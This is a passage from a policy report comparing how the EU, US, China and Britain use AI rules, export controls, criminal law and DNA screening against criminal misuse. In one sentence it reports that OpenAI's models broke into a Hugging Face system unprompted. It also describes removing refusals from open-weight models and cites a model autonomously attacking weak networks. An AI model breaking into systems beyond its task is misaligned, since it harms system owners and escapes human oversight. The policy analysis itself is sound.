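The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the EU chose its threshold to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies make. A lower threshold would have covered many firms whose models pose little danger. California's higher threshold and the revenue test in the two American states have the same purpose. California's legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

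European legislators also had reason to leave out ordinary crime, because fraud, hacking and the use of biological weapons were already illegal, as Elcano points out. Repeating those prohibitions for AI would have added paperwork without outlawing anything new. They left personal, non-professional use outside the Act partly because checking on it would require monitoring everyone who uses a chatbot. These are good reasons not to regulate users through the AI Act, but they don't explain why a developer need not consider how its model might help a fraudster. A better explanation is that a frontier model adds little to what a fraudster can already do with a cheap one.

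The EU has added separate rules to fill gaps that became politically intolerable. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban has no compute threshold, which suits the offence much better than a frontier threshold would. The Omnibus that introduced the ban also delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, until December 2027.

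### Burdens on developers and effects on attackers

Critics can fairly complain that all this work falls on companies that intend no harm, while laws such as SB 53 place no duties on the people who do. Elcano, which wants the AI Act strengthened, concedes that regulation misses malicious individuals and leaves criminal law to catch them later. It considers prosecution a weak deterrent when AI makes crime so much easier.

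The main purpose of developers' duties is to obstruct attackers rather than deter them, so the duties can work even on people who do not fear prison. Whether they work well enough depends on how easily attackers can get around them. In the earlier example, a rule prevented six attacks a year when 40 per cent of attackers used a covered model. If half of those attackers moved to an uncovered model that was just as helpful, the rule would prevent only three, and developers' costs would stay the same.

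Fraudsters can easily switch to less capable models. Someone trying to make a pathogen may get useful help only from the most capable models, and so would lose much of the benefit by switching. High compute thresholds therefore make more sense for mass-casualty weapons than for fraud. They make sense for hacking only while open-weight models remain some months behind the most capable ones.

The burden is also smaller than it first appears. The companies above all four thresholds are among the richest in the world, and several published safety frameworks before any law required one. Much of the extra cost comes from dealing with several authorities. After one serious incident, a developer might have to report to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days, and to the EU by a deadline that depends on the kind of harm. A common form and timetable would reduce that cost without weakening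 any safeguard.

The Future Society and other campaign groups that want stronger enforcement make a more damaging criticism. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they point out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including how much compute they used and how their tests turned out. An understated compute figure could take a model out of the systemic-risk rules, and a weak test could make a dangerous model look acceptable. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check these reports. The Commission has had the legal power to examine models itself since August. California and New York gave their officials no comparable power, so those officials will have to rely largely on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers.

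## China: registration, content rules and open-weight models

A Chinese developer must satisfy the government before it opens an AI service to the public, whereas officials in California and New York will depend largely on what developers publish and report. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the Chinese system a licensing regime. But the requirement applies to services for the Chinese public, and many leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights for anyone in the world to download. A criminal can therefore run one of those models privately without using the approved service.

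### From security assessment to filing number

The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on enforcing it. A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through these steps:

1. **Security assessment.** The company checks its training data and the model's answers. Technical requirements from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, called for at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second.
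2. **Filing.** The company applies through the local branch of the CAC. The duty covers services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", which is broad enough to include most public chatbots. Separate rules on algorithms and synthetic media use the same test, as 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, explain.
3. **Registration of apps.** A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model registers with the local branch instead. The app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.
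4. **Labelling.** AI-generated text, images, audio and video need a label that users can see and a hidden one in the file's metadata, according to Singh (2025), in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*.
5. **Supervision.** The company must stop illegal output, act against users who break the law, keep records and report them to the authorities.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services at the end of 2025. Officials therefore accepted about 50 filings a month in 2026, which leaves limited time to test each service in depth.

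Enforcement became much more active during 2026. A revised Cybersecurity Law, which includes provisions on AI and ties penalties to the severity of the violation, took effect at the start of the year, according to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*. In April the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI. Mehr News' *پاکسازی اکوسیستم هوش مصنوعی در چین* reports that in the first phase officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, closed over 26,000 accounts and took down nine open datasets. The regulator also penalised the video app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling failures, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). According to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), rules for AI companions and other human-like services followed in July, and the state planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law.

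Some of these measures would hinder a fraudster inside China. Rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' real identities, usually through a phone number, so an abusive account can be traced to a named person more often than in the West. The campaign also pushed companies to look for misuse. According to Mehr News, MiniMax improved its detection of people trying to make malware and phishing tools, and Zhipu trained filters to detect when a user's intentions shift over a long conversation.

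The assessment itself is a weaker obstacle. A model could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass, and a determined attacker may need only one answer. The 2024 requirements listed 31 risks, from inciting subversion and promoting terrorism to discrimination and breaches of privacy, but had no separate entry for help in making a weapon. A company can pass with a model that contains detailed information about nerve agents, if the model refuses enough of the test questions.

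When Chinese police inspected registered models and services in 2026, they found that most operators had focused their security work on reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). More than 200 services had not implemented the country's compulsory cyber security scheme. The police also warned that criminals were increasingly using AI to spread rumours and commit telephone and online fraud.

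### Terrorists in the governance framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework refers to terrorists much more clearly. Technical bodies working under the CAC first issued it in 2024 and revised it as version 2.0 in September 2025. It is guidance and creates no penalties. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and those that its use creates for society more widely.

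Version 2.0 warns that, without effective control, extremists and terrorists could use AI models to learn how to design, make and use nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that existing arms controls could fail. Training data includes basic theory about these weapons, and models can now look up more as they answer. Version 2.0 also covers cyberattacks and ordinary crime, and warns that criminals could turn open-source models into malicious ones. Mills reports that version 3.0, published in September 2026, extends the framework to AI agents and open-source models.

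The weapons warning would fit easily into a British or American policy paper, but its heading, which refers to a loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities, might confuse a Western reader. The document uses the same Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, for a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for power. British and American officials usually reserve "loss of control" for that kind of AI and describe a terrorist's use of AI as misuse. A Chinese official and a Western one may therefore agree that loss of control is dangerous but have different dangers in mind.

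The larger difference is that Chinese officials treat political content and public order as parts of security. An article that the CAC published in September 2026 listed cyberattacks and data leaks alongside false content and the manipulation of public opinion, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA* (2026). Britain's AISI, by contrast, has said that it does not look into freedom of speech, and California counts only deaths, serious injuries and very large losses. The EU is somewhat closer to China because its Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation, but the code imposes no duty to protect a government from criticism.

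Combining these aims has drawbacks even if the only goal is to stop criminals. The identity checks and records that would help catch fraudsters also help catch dissidents, so people with lawful but unwelcome opinions have a reason to avoid the supervised services. Companies also have an incentive to work hardest on preventing the failures that officials punish most, and the police findings suggest that they have done so.

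### What publishing the weights takes away

The filing rules work because a provider stands between the model and its user. Publishing the weights removes the provider.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Works | Works, if testers assume that users will remove the refusals |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Works | Works until somebody trains the skill back in |
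| Refusals and filters | Developer can improve them at any time | Users can remove them |
| Account checks | Identify a user or shut one out | None, since nobody needs an account |
| Monitoring | Can reveal repeated attempts | None on private machines |
| Recall | Developer can withdraw the model | Copies stay in circulation |

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, British and American testers concluded that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone directed it and gave it a way in. Many small businesses and local clinics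 have networks like this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model could not manage the hardest exploits.

### Beijing's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that would apply to model weights. They would ban exports of six AI technologies, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require licences for another 17, including AI that helps to find software flaws.

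The Commerce Ministry justified the controls partly by the risk of misuse. Its spokesperson warned of harm to national and common security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained such tools (ITHome, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026; quotation as translated in Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The spokesperson also said that the aim was to keep AI under human control. The ministry named critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems as targets, but did not mention ordinary victims of fraud.

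A large model would need a licence if it met any of three tests: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The compute threshold matches California's, but no released Chinese model is thought to have reached it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and identifies four that meet the parameter test. Parameter count is a better test for Chinese developers, who are short of chips and often build very large models with relatively few active parameters, although a developer could still avoid it by stopping just below 2 trillion.

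Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, but the rest of the proposal, which covers bans and licences, is still a draft, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open release within a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

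The draft would also give open-weight developers automatic licences and exempt technology already in the public domain. The exemption gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, thinks the priority is monitoring rather than obstruction, but adds in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the ministries would gain the means to delay or block a release. That power matters far more than the paperwork for keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists. The draft does not commit the ministries to testing a model before they grant an automatic licence.

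### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A week after the draft appeared, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and it published the weights in early November. The company had kept general coding skills but removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the predecessor's score as 33 per cent.

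The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57.5-point gain over its predecessor. General coding ability probably explains most of the remaining gain, since the skills used to write and debug software also help in finding flaws in it. Filtering may work better for biology, where a developer can leave out work on dangerous pathogens and still have a useful general assistant.

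Even so, this kind of safeguard has an advantage over refusals. A user can remove a refusal because the knowledge behind it is still in the weights. But to teach the model a skill it never learnt, the user needs suitable training material and the expertise to use it. A criminal gang might manage that, and a state certainly could, but a lone beginner probably couldn't.

Moonshot's stated aim was not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard is less strict than it sounds, because the frontier includes closed models. If a closed model already scores 95 per cent, an open model that scores 94 does not extend the frontier, but it lacks the closed model's monitoring and account checks. The risk of criminal misuse is better judged by comparing a new open model with the best model that criminals can already run unsupervised. By that measure, K3.1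 Pro greatly improved on its predecessor in Moonshot's test.

Other Chinese companies took different precautions. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Alibaba went furthest and withheld the weights of its latest flagship, so it can still use every safeguard available to a hosted service.

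### Two worries in the House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, after spending seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb runs Alibaba models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, and the coding company Cursor built its flagship on a Moonshot model.

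Low prices are a large part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). In August, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

The chairs run together two worries that call for different remedies.

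| | Supply chain | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A Chinese developer, or the Chinese state acting through it | Anyone who downloads the weights |
| Who is exposed | Companies and agencies that run the model | Anyone with weak defences, even if they use no Chinese AI |
| The chairs' example | Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace | Breaches of South Korean banks in September and October |
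| Recommendations that would help | Bans in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure; a list of the models inside each product | Sharing information on threats; stronger defences |

Press reports indicate that the attacker in the South Korean case used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. That attacker would still have both if every American company deleted its Chinese models. The main recommendation, a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, would therefore do nothing to stop criminals from using these models. The ban may be sensible for other reasons, since a company that depends on a foreign supplier can face higher prices or lose access later.

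The evidence for the supply-chain worry is also weaker than the Huawei comparison suggests. Uren finds the chairs "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks because they argue mainly that ordinary evaluations might miss something, which he points out is true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which would limit the damage from deliberate or accidental flaws. The worry about dependence seems better founded. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models over geopolitical risk.

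The chairs' strongest evidence on criminal use is an American developer's report in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber security. However, five months is close to six, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July. The evidence is therefore stronger for a short lead than for the lead having disappeared.

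The chairs want a national programme to build American open-weight models. This would reduce dependence on China, but an American model with the same capabilities would be just as useful to a hacker. Hedlin proposes making safer models a national priority. That could help if Chinese developers copied the methods, but a hacker could still download the most dangerous model available.

### Whether to restrict open weights

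Supporters of restrictions point out that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The release could also harm people who had no say in it, and a pathogen could spread beyond the country that allowed it. This reasoning supports caution about a small number of very capable models but gives little reason to restrict the thousands of ordinary ones.

Opponents reply that defenders need the same models. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations to inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A hospital may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to send its code and records to a company abroad. The 9.5-point loss in K3.1 Pro's ability to find flaws would hinder the hospital's security staff as much as it would hinder an attacker. Researchers can also look inside an open model and retrain it, which a closed service rarely permits.

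Another argument for open-weight models is that nobody can cut off access to weights on a local machine. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, users around the world lost it overnight. An *Economist* leader carried by Mint argued more broadly that holding back several generations of capable models would give great power to the few with access and cause chaos when the rest caught up. It also called a permanent ban on Chinese models unworkable, since the Chinese home market would keep their makers in business.

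A ban would be hard to enforce, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For the largest models, one may be access to rented hardware. At half a byte per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model takes up 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 19 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it from a cloud company, which can check its customers and close their accounts. These controls would restore some of the safeguards that are lost when a model is published. They would not work against states or against smaller models that fit on a laptop, and developers keep making smaller models more capable.

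A less drastic measure is to delay publishing the weights. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after introducing the model. If developers kept a model as a hosted service for longer, they could see how people try to abuse it while they can still respond, and defenders would have time to fix the flaws it finds. Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models, so Beijing is much better placed than Washington to require such a delay, and its draft licensing system could provide the legal authority.

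## Criminal law for users and checks on dangerous materials

Once a model's weights are public, a government cannot recall them, but it can still punish people who misuse the model and restrict some of the materials they need. Criminal law applies whichever model the offender used, so an attacker cannot escape it by switching to one below a compute threshold. However, it often comes too late, because police may not hear of a plan until someone has carried it out. Governments are therefore also interested in checks between a model and an attack, such as identity verification for sensitive capabilities and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

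### Section 4 of the American order

Section 4 of President Trump's June 2026 order has the heading "Protection Against Criminal Actors". In it, the White House tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses AI during a break-in to further another crime. It names three statutes, all of them decades old:

- 18 U.S.C. 1028 punishes identity fraud, such as making false identity documents or using another person's identifying details to commit a crime.
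- 18 U.S.C. 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access computers without permission to take information, damage them with malicious code or threaten such damage to extort money.
- 18 U.S.C. 1343 punishes wire fraud, meaning a scheme to obtain money or property by deception using telephone, internet or other electronic communications across state or national borders.

The order creates no new offence, because only Congress can define a federal crime. There was also little need for one, since existing statutes punish theft and deception whatever tool the offender used. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* describes Section 4 as a direction to enforce those statutes. The new priority matters only if it moves investigators and prosecutors from other work. Outsiders will find it hard to tell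 whether it has, because the section includes no budget, deadline or duty to publish figures.

The priority is also narrower than the list of statutes suggests. The list includes wire fraud, but section 4 concerns people who break into computers. A fraudster who phones a pensioner using a cloned voice commits wire fraud without breaking into a computer, so the priority doesn't cover him.

Section 4 explicitly covers people who use AI agents to steal data. It does not help when a model breaks into a system unprompted, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person who intended the access or knew about it.

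### Britain's offence for abuse-image tools

In Britain, making or possessing indecent images of children was already a crime, but owning software built to make them was not. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closed that gap by making it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a computer file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the tool. Company directors and managers who consent to the offence are also guilty, and British courts can try British nationals and companies for what they do abroad.

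The words "made or adapted for use" protect the makers of ordinary image generators, even ones that could produce abuse images. The offence clearly covers a copy that somebody has retrained on abuse images. If somebody removed a copy's filters for all purposes, the case is harder, because prosecutors would have to prove that the person adapted it specifically to produce abuse images.

People accused of possessing or supplying a tool have a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. A website that stores its users' files is not liable unless it learns that one of them is such a tool and fails to remove it promptly. The Act therefore gives platforms for sharing models a reason to act on complaints, but little reason to search for such tools themselves.

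People acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence, as do the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Developers who want to check whether an ordinary model can make abuse images have a different problem, because if it can, the test produces an illegal image. In November 2025, while the Act was still a bill, ministers proposed a scheme to authorise developers and child-protection charities to run such tests.

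The offence will apply across the United Kingdom, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offence did not take effect when the bill became law, and the official text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators* still marked it as "prospective" (not yet in force) in late August 2026.

### Terrorism law and chatbots

Britain already has unusually broad terrorism offences, some of which apply long before an attack. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), Jonathan Hall, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined how these offences apply to AI. The table draws on his analysis.

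| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | How it could apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing terrorism (Terrorism Act 2006, section 5) | Any act of preparation, with intent to commit terrorism or help someone else commit it | Asking a chatbot to help with a planned attack; building a model meant to help attackers |
| Possessing an article for terrorism (Terrorism Act 2000, section 57) | Circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose | Possessing the phone or laptop used to ask the questions |
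| Possessing useful information (Terrorism Act 2000, section 58) | Information that by its nature would help a terrorist; no terrorist intent needed | Keeping a chatbot's attack instructions, or a model specially adapted to give them |
| Sharing terrorist publications (Terrorism Act 2006, section 2) | Intent to encourage or assist terrorism, or recklessness about it | Passing on propaganda made with AI |
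| Encouraging or assisting crime (Serious Crime Act 2007) | Intent to help or, for some crimes, belief that the crime will happen and that the act will help | Supplying a model to someone for use in an attack |

Hall concluded that these laws cover the planning of attacks "generously". He found the law weakest on chatbots that draw people into terrorism. Because a chatbot is not a person, it commits no offence by encouraging its user to commit terrorism, and a user who urges a chatbot to commit terrorism does not commit the offence of encouragement. Someone who uses a general model to teach himself terrorist tactics also does not commit the offence of receiving terrorist training, because no other person has trained him.

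In an earlier newspaper article, Hall called for new laws against chatbots that radicalise people, according to the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. He was more cautious in his 2025 report, saying that he knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise people and that the makers of one might be impossible to identify or live overseas.

Hall considered an offence modelled on the ban on hacking tools in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but a broad version could wrongly catch the makers of general models. A maker can be virtually certain that at least one of its millions of users will produce terrorist content, and English courts may treat that certainty as intent. Limiting the offence to tools designed to produce terrorist content would avoid this problem, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that purpose. Hall therefore preferred an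 offence covering software designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality.

Ministers only partly took up Hall's recommendation. In *Response to the 2023 annual report*, Home Secretary Mahmood (2025) agreed that existing law generally covers people who intend to use AI for terrorism, and acknowledged that it is harder to apply to developers and data engineers. She agreed to include the recommendation in the government's work on AI legislation, but did not promise to create an offence. Rupert Jones succeeded Hall as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation in November 2026, according to the reviewer's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website*.

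### A cloned voice, a planned attack and an unwitting developer

A man who clones a woman's voice from a video and uses it to phone her father and ask for $5,000 to get her out of trouble commits wire fraud in the United States and fraud by false representation under Britain's Fraud Act 2006. Intent is easy to prove because he impersonated the daughter to ask for money. The American identity fraud statute lists a "voice print" among the details that can identify a person, so prosecutors could argue that the clone counts as one. Finding the caller is harder, since he may be in another country with a disposable phone number. The company that made the cloning software would be guilty only if it knew about or intended the fraud, which prosecutors might be able to prove if it had marketed the software to fraudsters.

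A man in Britain who asks a chatbot to help him plan a van attack on a crowd is preparing terrorism if he has a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and he could get life imprisonment. He is probably guilty even if the chatbot refuses, because the offence covers any conduct in preparation. If the chatbot gives him usable instructions and he keeps them, he could also face up to 15 years for possessing them, even without proof that he meant to use them. Journalists and academics with a good reason to hold such material have a defence.

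A chat log alone doesn't prove why a suspect typed what he did. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office spent hours getting attack plans out of chatbots, and their logs might look much like a suspect's. Prosecutors would therefore look for evidence of intent in purchases, visits to the intended target or messages to friends.

Motive also matters. In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, and the authorities did not classify the attack as terrorism. Hall (2025), in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, advised against widening the definition of terrorism but suggested a new offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist motive. The UK government has since promised to criminalise such planning, and *The King's Speech 2026* (UK government, 2026) named a National Security Bill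 as the government's response to Southport. Under such an offence, the man with the van could be guilty whatever his motive.

American prosecutors would have more trouble at this early stage. They would usually need to prove either an attempt, which requires a substantial step towards the crime, or a conspiracy, which requires another human participant.

Finally, if the chatbot did help but nobody at the company wanted an attack, the offences that require intent do not apply. Under the Serious Crime Act, belief is enough for certain crimes, and the company might well believe that some users are planning violence. But Parliament excluded the preparation offence from that rule. The company could also argue that it was reasonable to offer a useful general product. Hall thought prosecutors would struggle to prove belief about the information offence unless the model had been specially adapted.

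The company's legal position changes if an employee reads the man's messages and does nothing. English law sometimes punishes people who create a danger and then ignore it, as in the case of a man who accidentally set a mattress alight with a cigarette and went to sleep in another room. Hall thought it "highly doubtful" that this duty to act extends to the creators of AI models. But withholding information that you believe could help prevent an act of terrorism is a separate offence in Britain, and it could apply to the employee. This offence gives companies a reason to report what they find, but it may also discourage them from looking closely.

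In most cases, then, a careless developer has committed no crime. Legislators who want developers to take more care have to impose duties on them directly, as the EU and California have done.

### What punishment can prevent

Criminal law has the major advantage of targeting people who intend harm. A biologist can still ask about viruses, and a security researcher about software flaws, as long as neither intends a crime. Criminal law also covers fraud and ordinary violence, which American frontier AI laws leave out.

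Criminal law's deterrent effect depends on how likely offenders are to be caught. If courts convict 1 fraudster in 200 and sentence each to ten years, the average penalty per fraudster is about 18 days in prison. Doubling the sentence would raise that to about 36 days, but criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. A gang in a country that refuses extradition has even less to fear, as does an attacker who expects to die.

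Terrorism law depends less on deterrence because it makes preparation a crime, so police can arrest a plotter before the attack. They still have to learn of the plot. A hosted chatbot's provider may have records that reveal it, but any records from an open-weight model are on the plotter's own computer, which police usually examine only once they suspect him.

Hall (2026) warned in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that early-stage offences tend to spread from terrorism law into ordinary criminal law. He cited a government bill that borrowed the offence of possessing useful information to tackle organised immigration crime, and pointed out that nobody independently reviews such powers outside terrorism law. The mass-casualty offence he proposed is another example of this spread, although the harm it addresses is comparable to that of terrorism.

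### Identity checks and privacy

Identity checks let a developer offer most of a model's abilities to everyone while reserving the most dangerous ones for people who show who they are and why they need access. Anthropic did something similar when it limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Trump's order also provides for "trusted partners", but Latham & Watkins note that officials had not yet developed criteria for choosing them.

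When a company verifies users' identities, it is harder for someone whose account was closed to return under a new name, and police have a person to look for. The company also has to check that users have a legitimate reason for access, since a terrorist may have a valid passport. Even then, a legitimate user could pass answers to somebody else, much as outside contacts helped Boko Haram when a platform refused a request. Strict checks can also shut out people without a well-known employer, such as independent researchers and the staff of small clinics.

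The privacy objection is strongest against monitoring everyone. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and may stop if they think someone is reading. Monitoring everyone would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence, and its monitoring system detects 90 per cent of the plotters but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users. It would flag 900 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about 1 in 560 of those flagged would be dangerous. No police force could investigate them all, and many would be novelists, worried parents or people in distress.

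Supporters of monitoring reply that hosted services already keep records and watch for abuse, and that banks report suspicious payments without reading every customer's letters. Software can do the first check, and staff can review only serious cases. The company can report only credible threats to the police and delete the rest of the records after a fixed period. These limits would help, but Hall's warning applies here too. Once records exist, other agencies will find uses for them. China's identity checks have the same drawback.

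A narrow check is much easier to defend. Suppose 20,000 people apply to use a model's advanced biology functions, ten of them have bad intentions, and reviewers flag nine of those ten along with 1 per cent of the rest. The reviewers would then have about 209 applications to examine, and about 1 in 23 would be dangerous. A small team could manage that without anyone having to read other users' conversations.

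### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that build it to order from a sequence the customer sends. Someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen might need the same service, so a check at this point can stop a person whom a model has already helped. Screening has four steps:

1. **Customer.** The company establishes who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.
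2. **Sequence.** Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. **Decision.** If nothing looks wrong, the company makes the DNA. If there is a match, trained staff ask more questions, then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities.
4. **Record.** The company keeps the order and the reasons for its decision, so that investigators can trace the DNA later.

The customer and sequence checks depend on each other. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but the same order from an unknown buyer with no laboratory would be alarming.

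In Britain, screening of synthetic DNA sales is voluntary. The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, applies to everyone who buys or sells it in the country. In August 2026, ministers were considering a law that would require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate and to inform the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

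*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to the Biden administration's decision to tie screening to research money. Under the resulting 2024 framework, scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic nucleic acids from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than a year later, congressional researchers could not determine whether officials had done so, according to Legis1 (2026). In early September 2026 the government's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still described the new framework as forthcoming.

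Many of the largest gaps in the American system concern who has to take part. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that the 2024 framework created no duty for companies or customers outside federally funded research. The same gap affects benchtop synthesisers, machines that let laboratories make DNA in-house. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common screening standard, but membership is voluntary.

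In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

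The EU has no common rule, and its member states have differing rules or none. The European Commission's Biotech Act, still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), would introduce screening and reporting duties that also cover benchtop machines (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). The EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups wants to go further, with controls like those on the ingredients of illegal drugs and licences for recipients of the most dangerous products (EESC, 2026). Licensing would take the hardest judgements away from companies that profit from each sale, but it could delay legitimate research.

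A law could make every company screen orders, but it would not fix the limits of screening software. Most of this software looks for resemblance to known threats, so it is less reliable for unfamiliar designs, including those that AI helps to create, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. This makes checks on customers more important and gives governments a reason to fund better software alongside any new duty to screen.

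The cost of screening seems modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British estimate that each £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits, and notes that free software has made screening cheaper. The estimate depends on the likelihood of a very rare attack. If it overstates that likelihood by a factor of more than 3.5, and the benefits in proportion, screening costs more than it saves. But the case for screening does not rest on AI alone, since the same check can stop someone who learnt from a textbook.

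## How governments compare themselves with other jurisdictions

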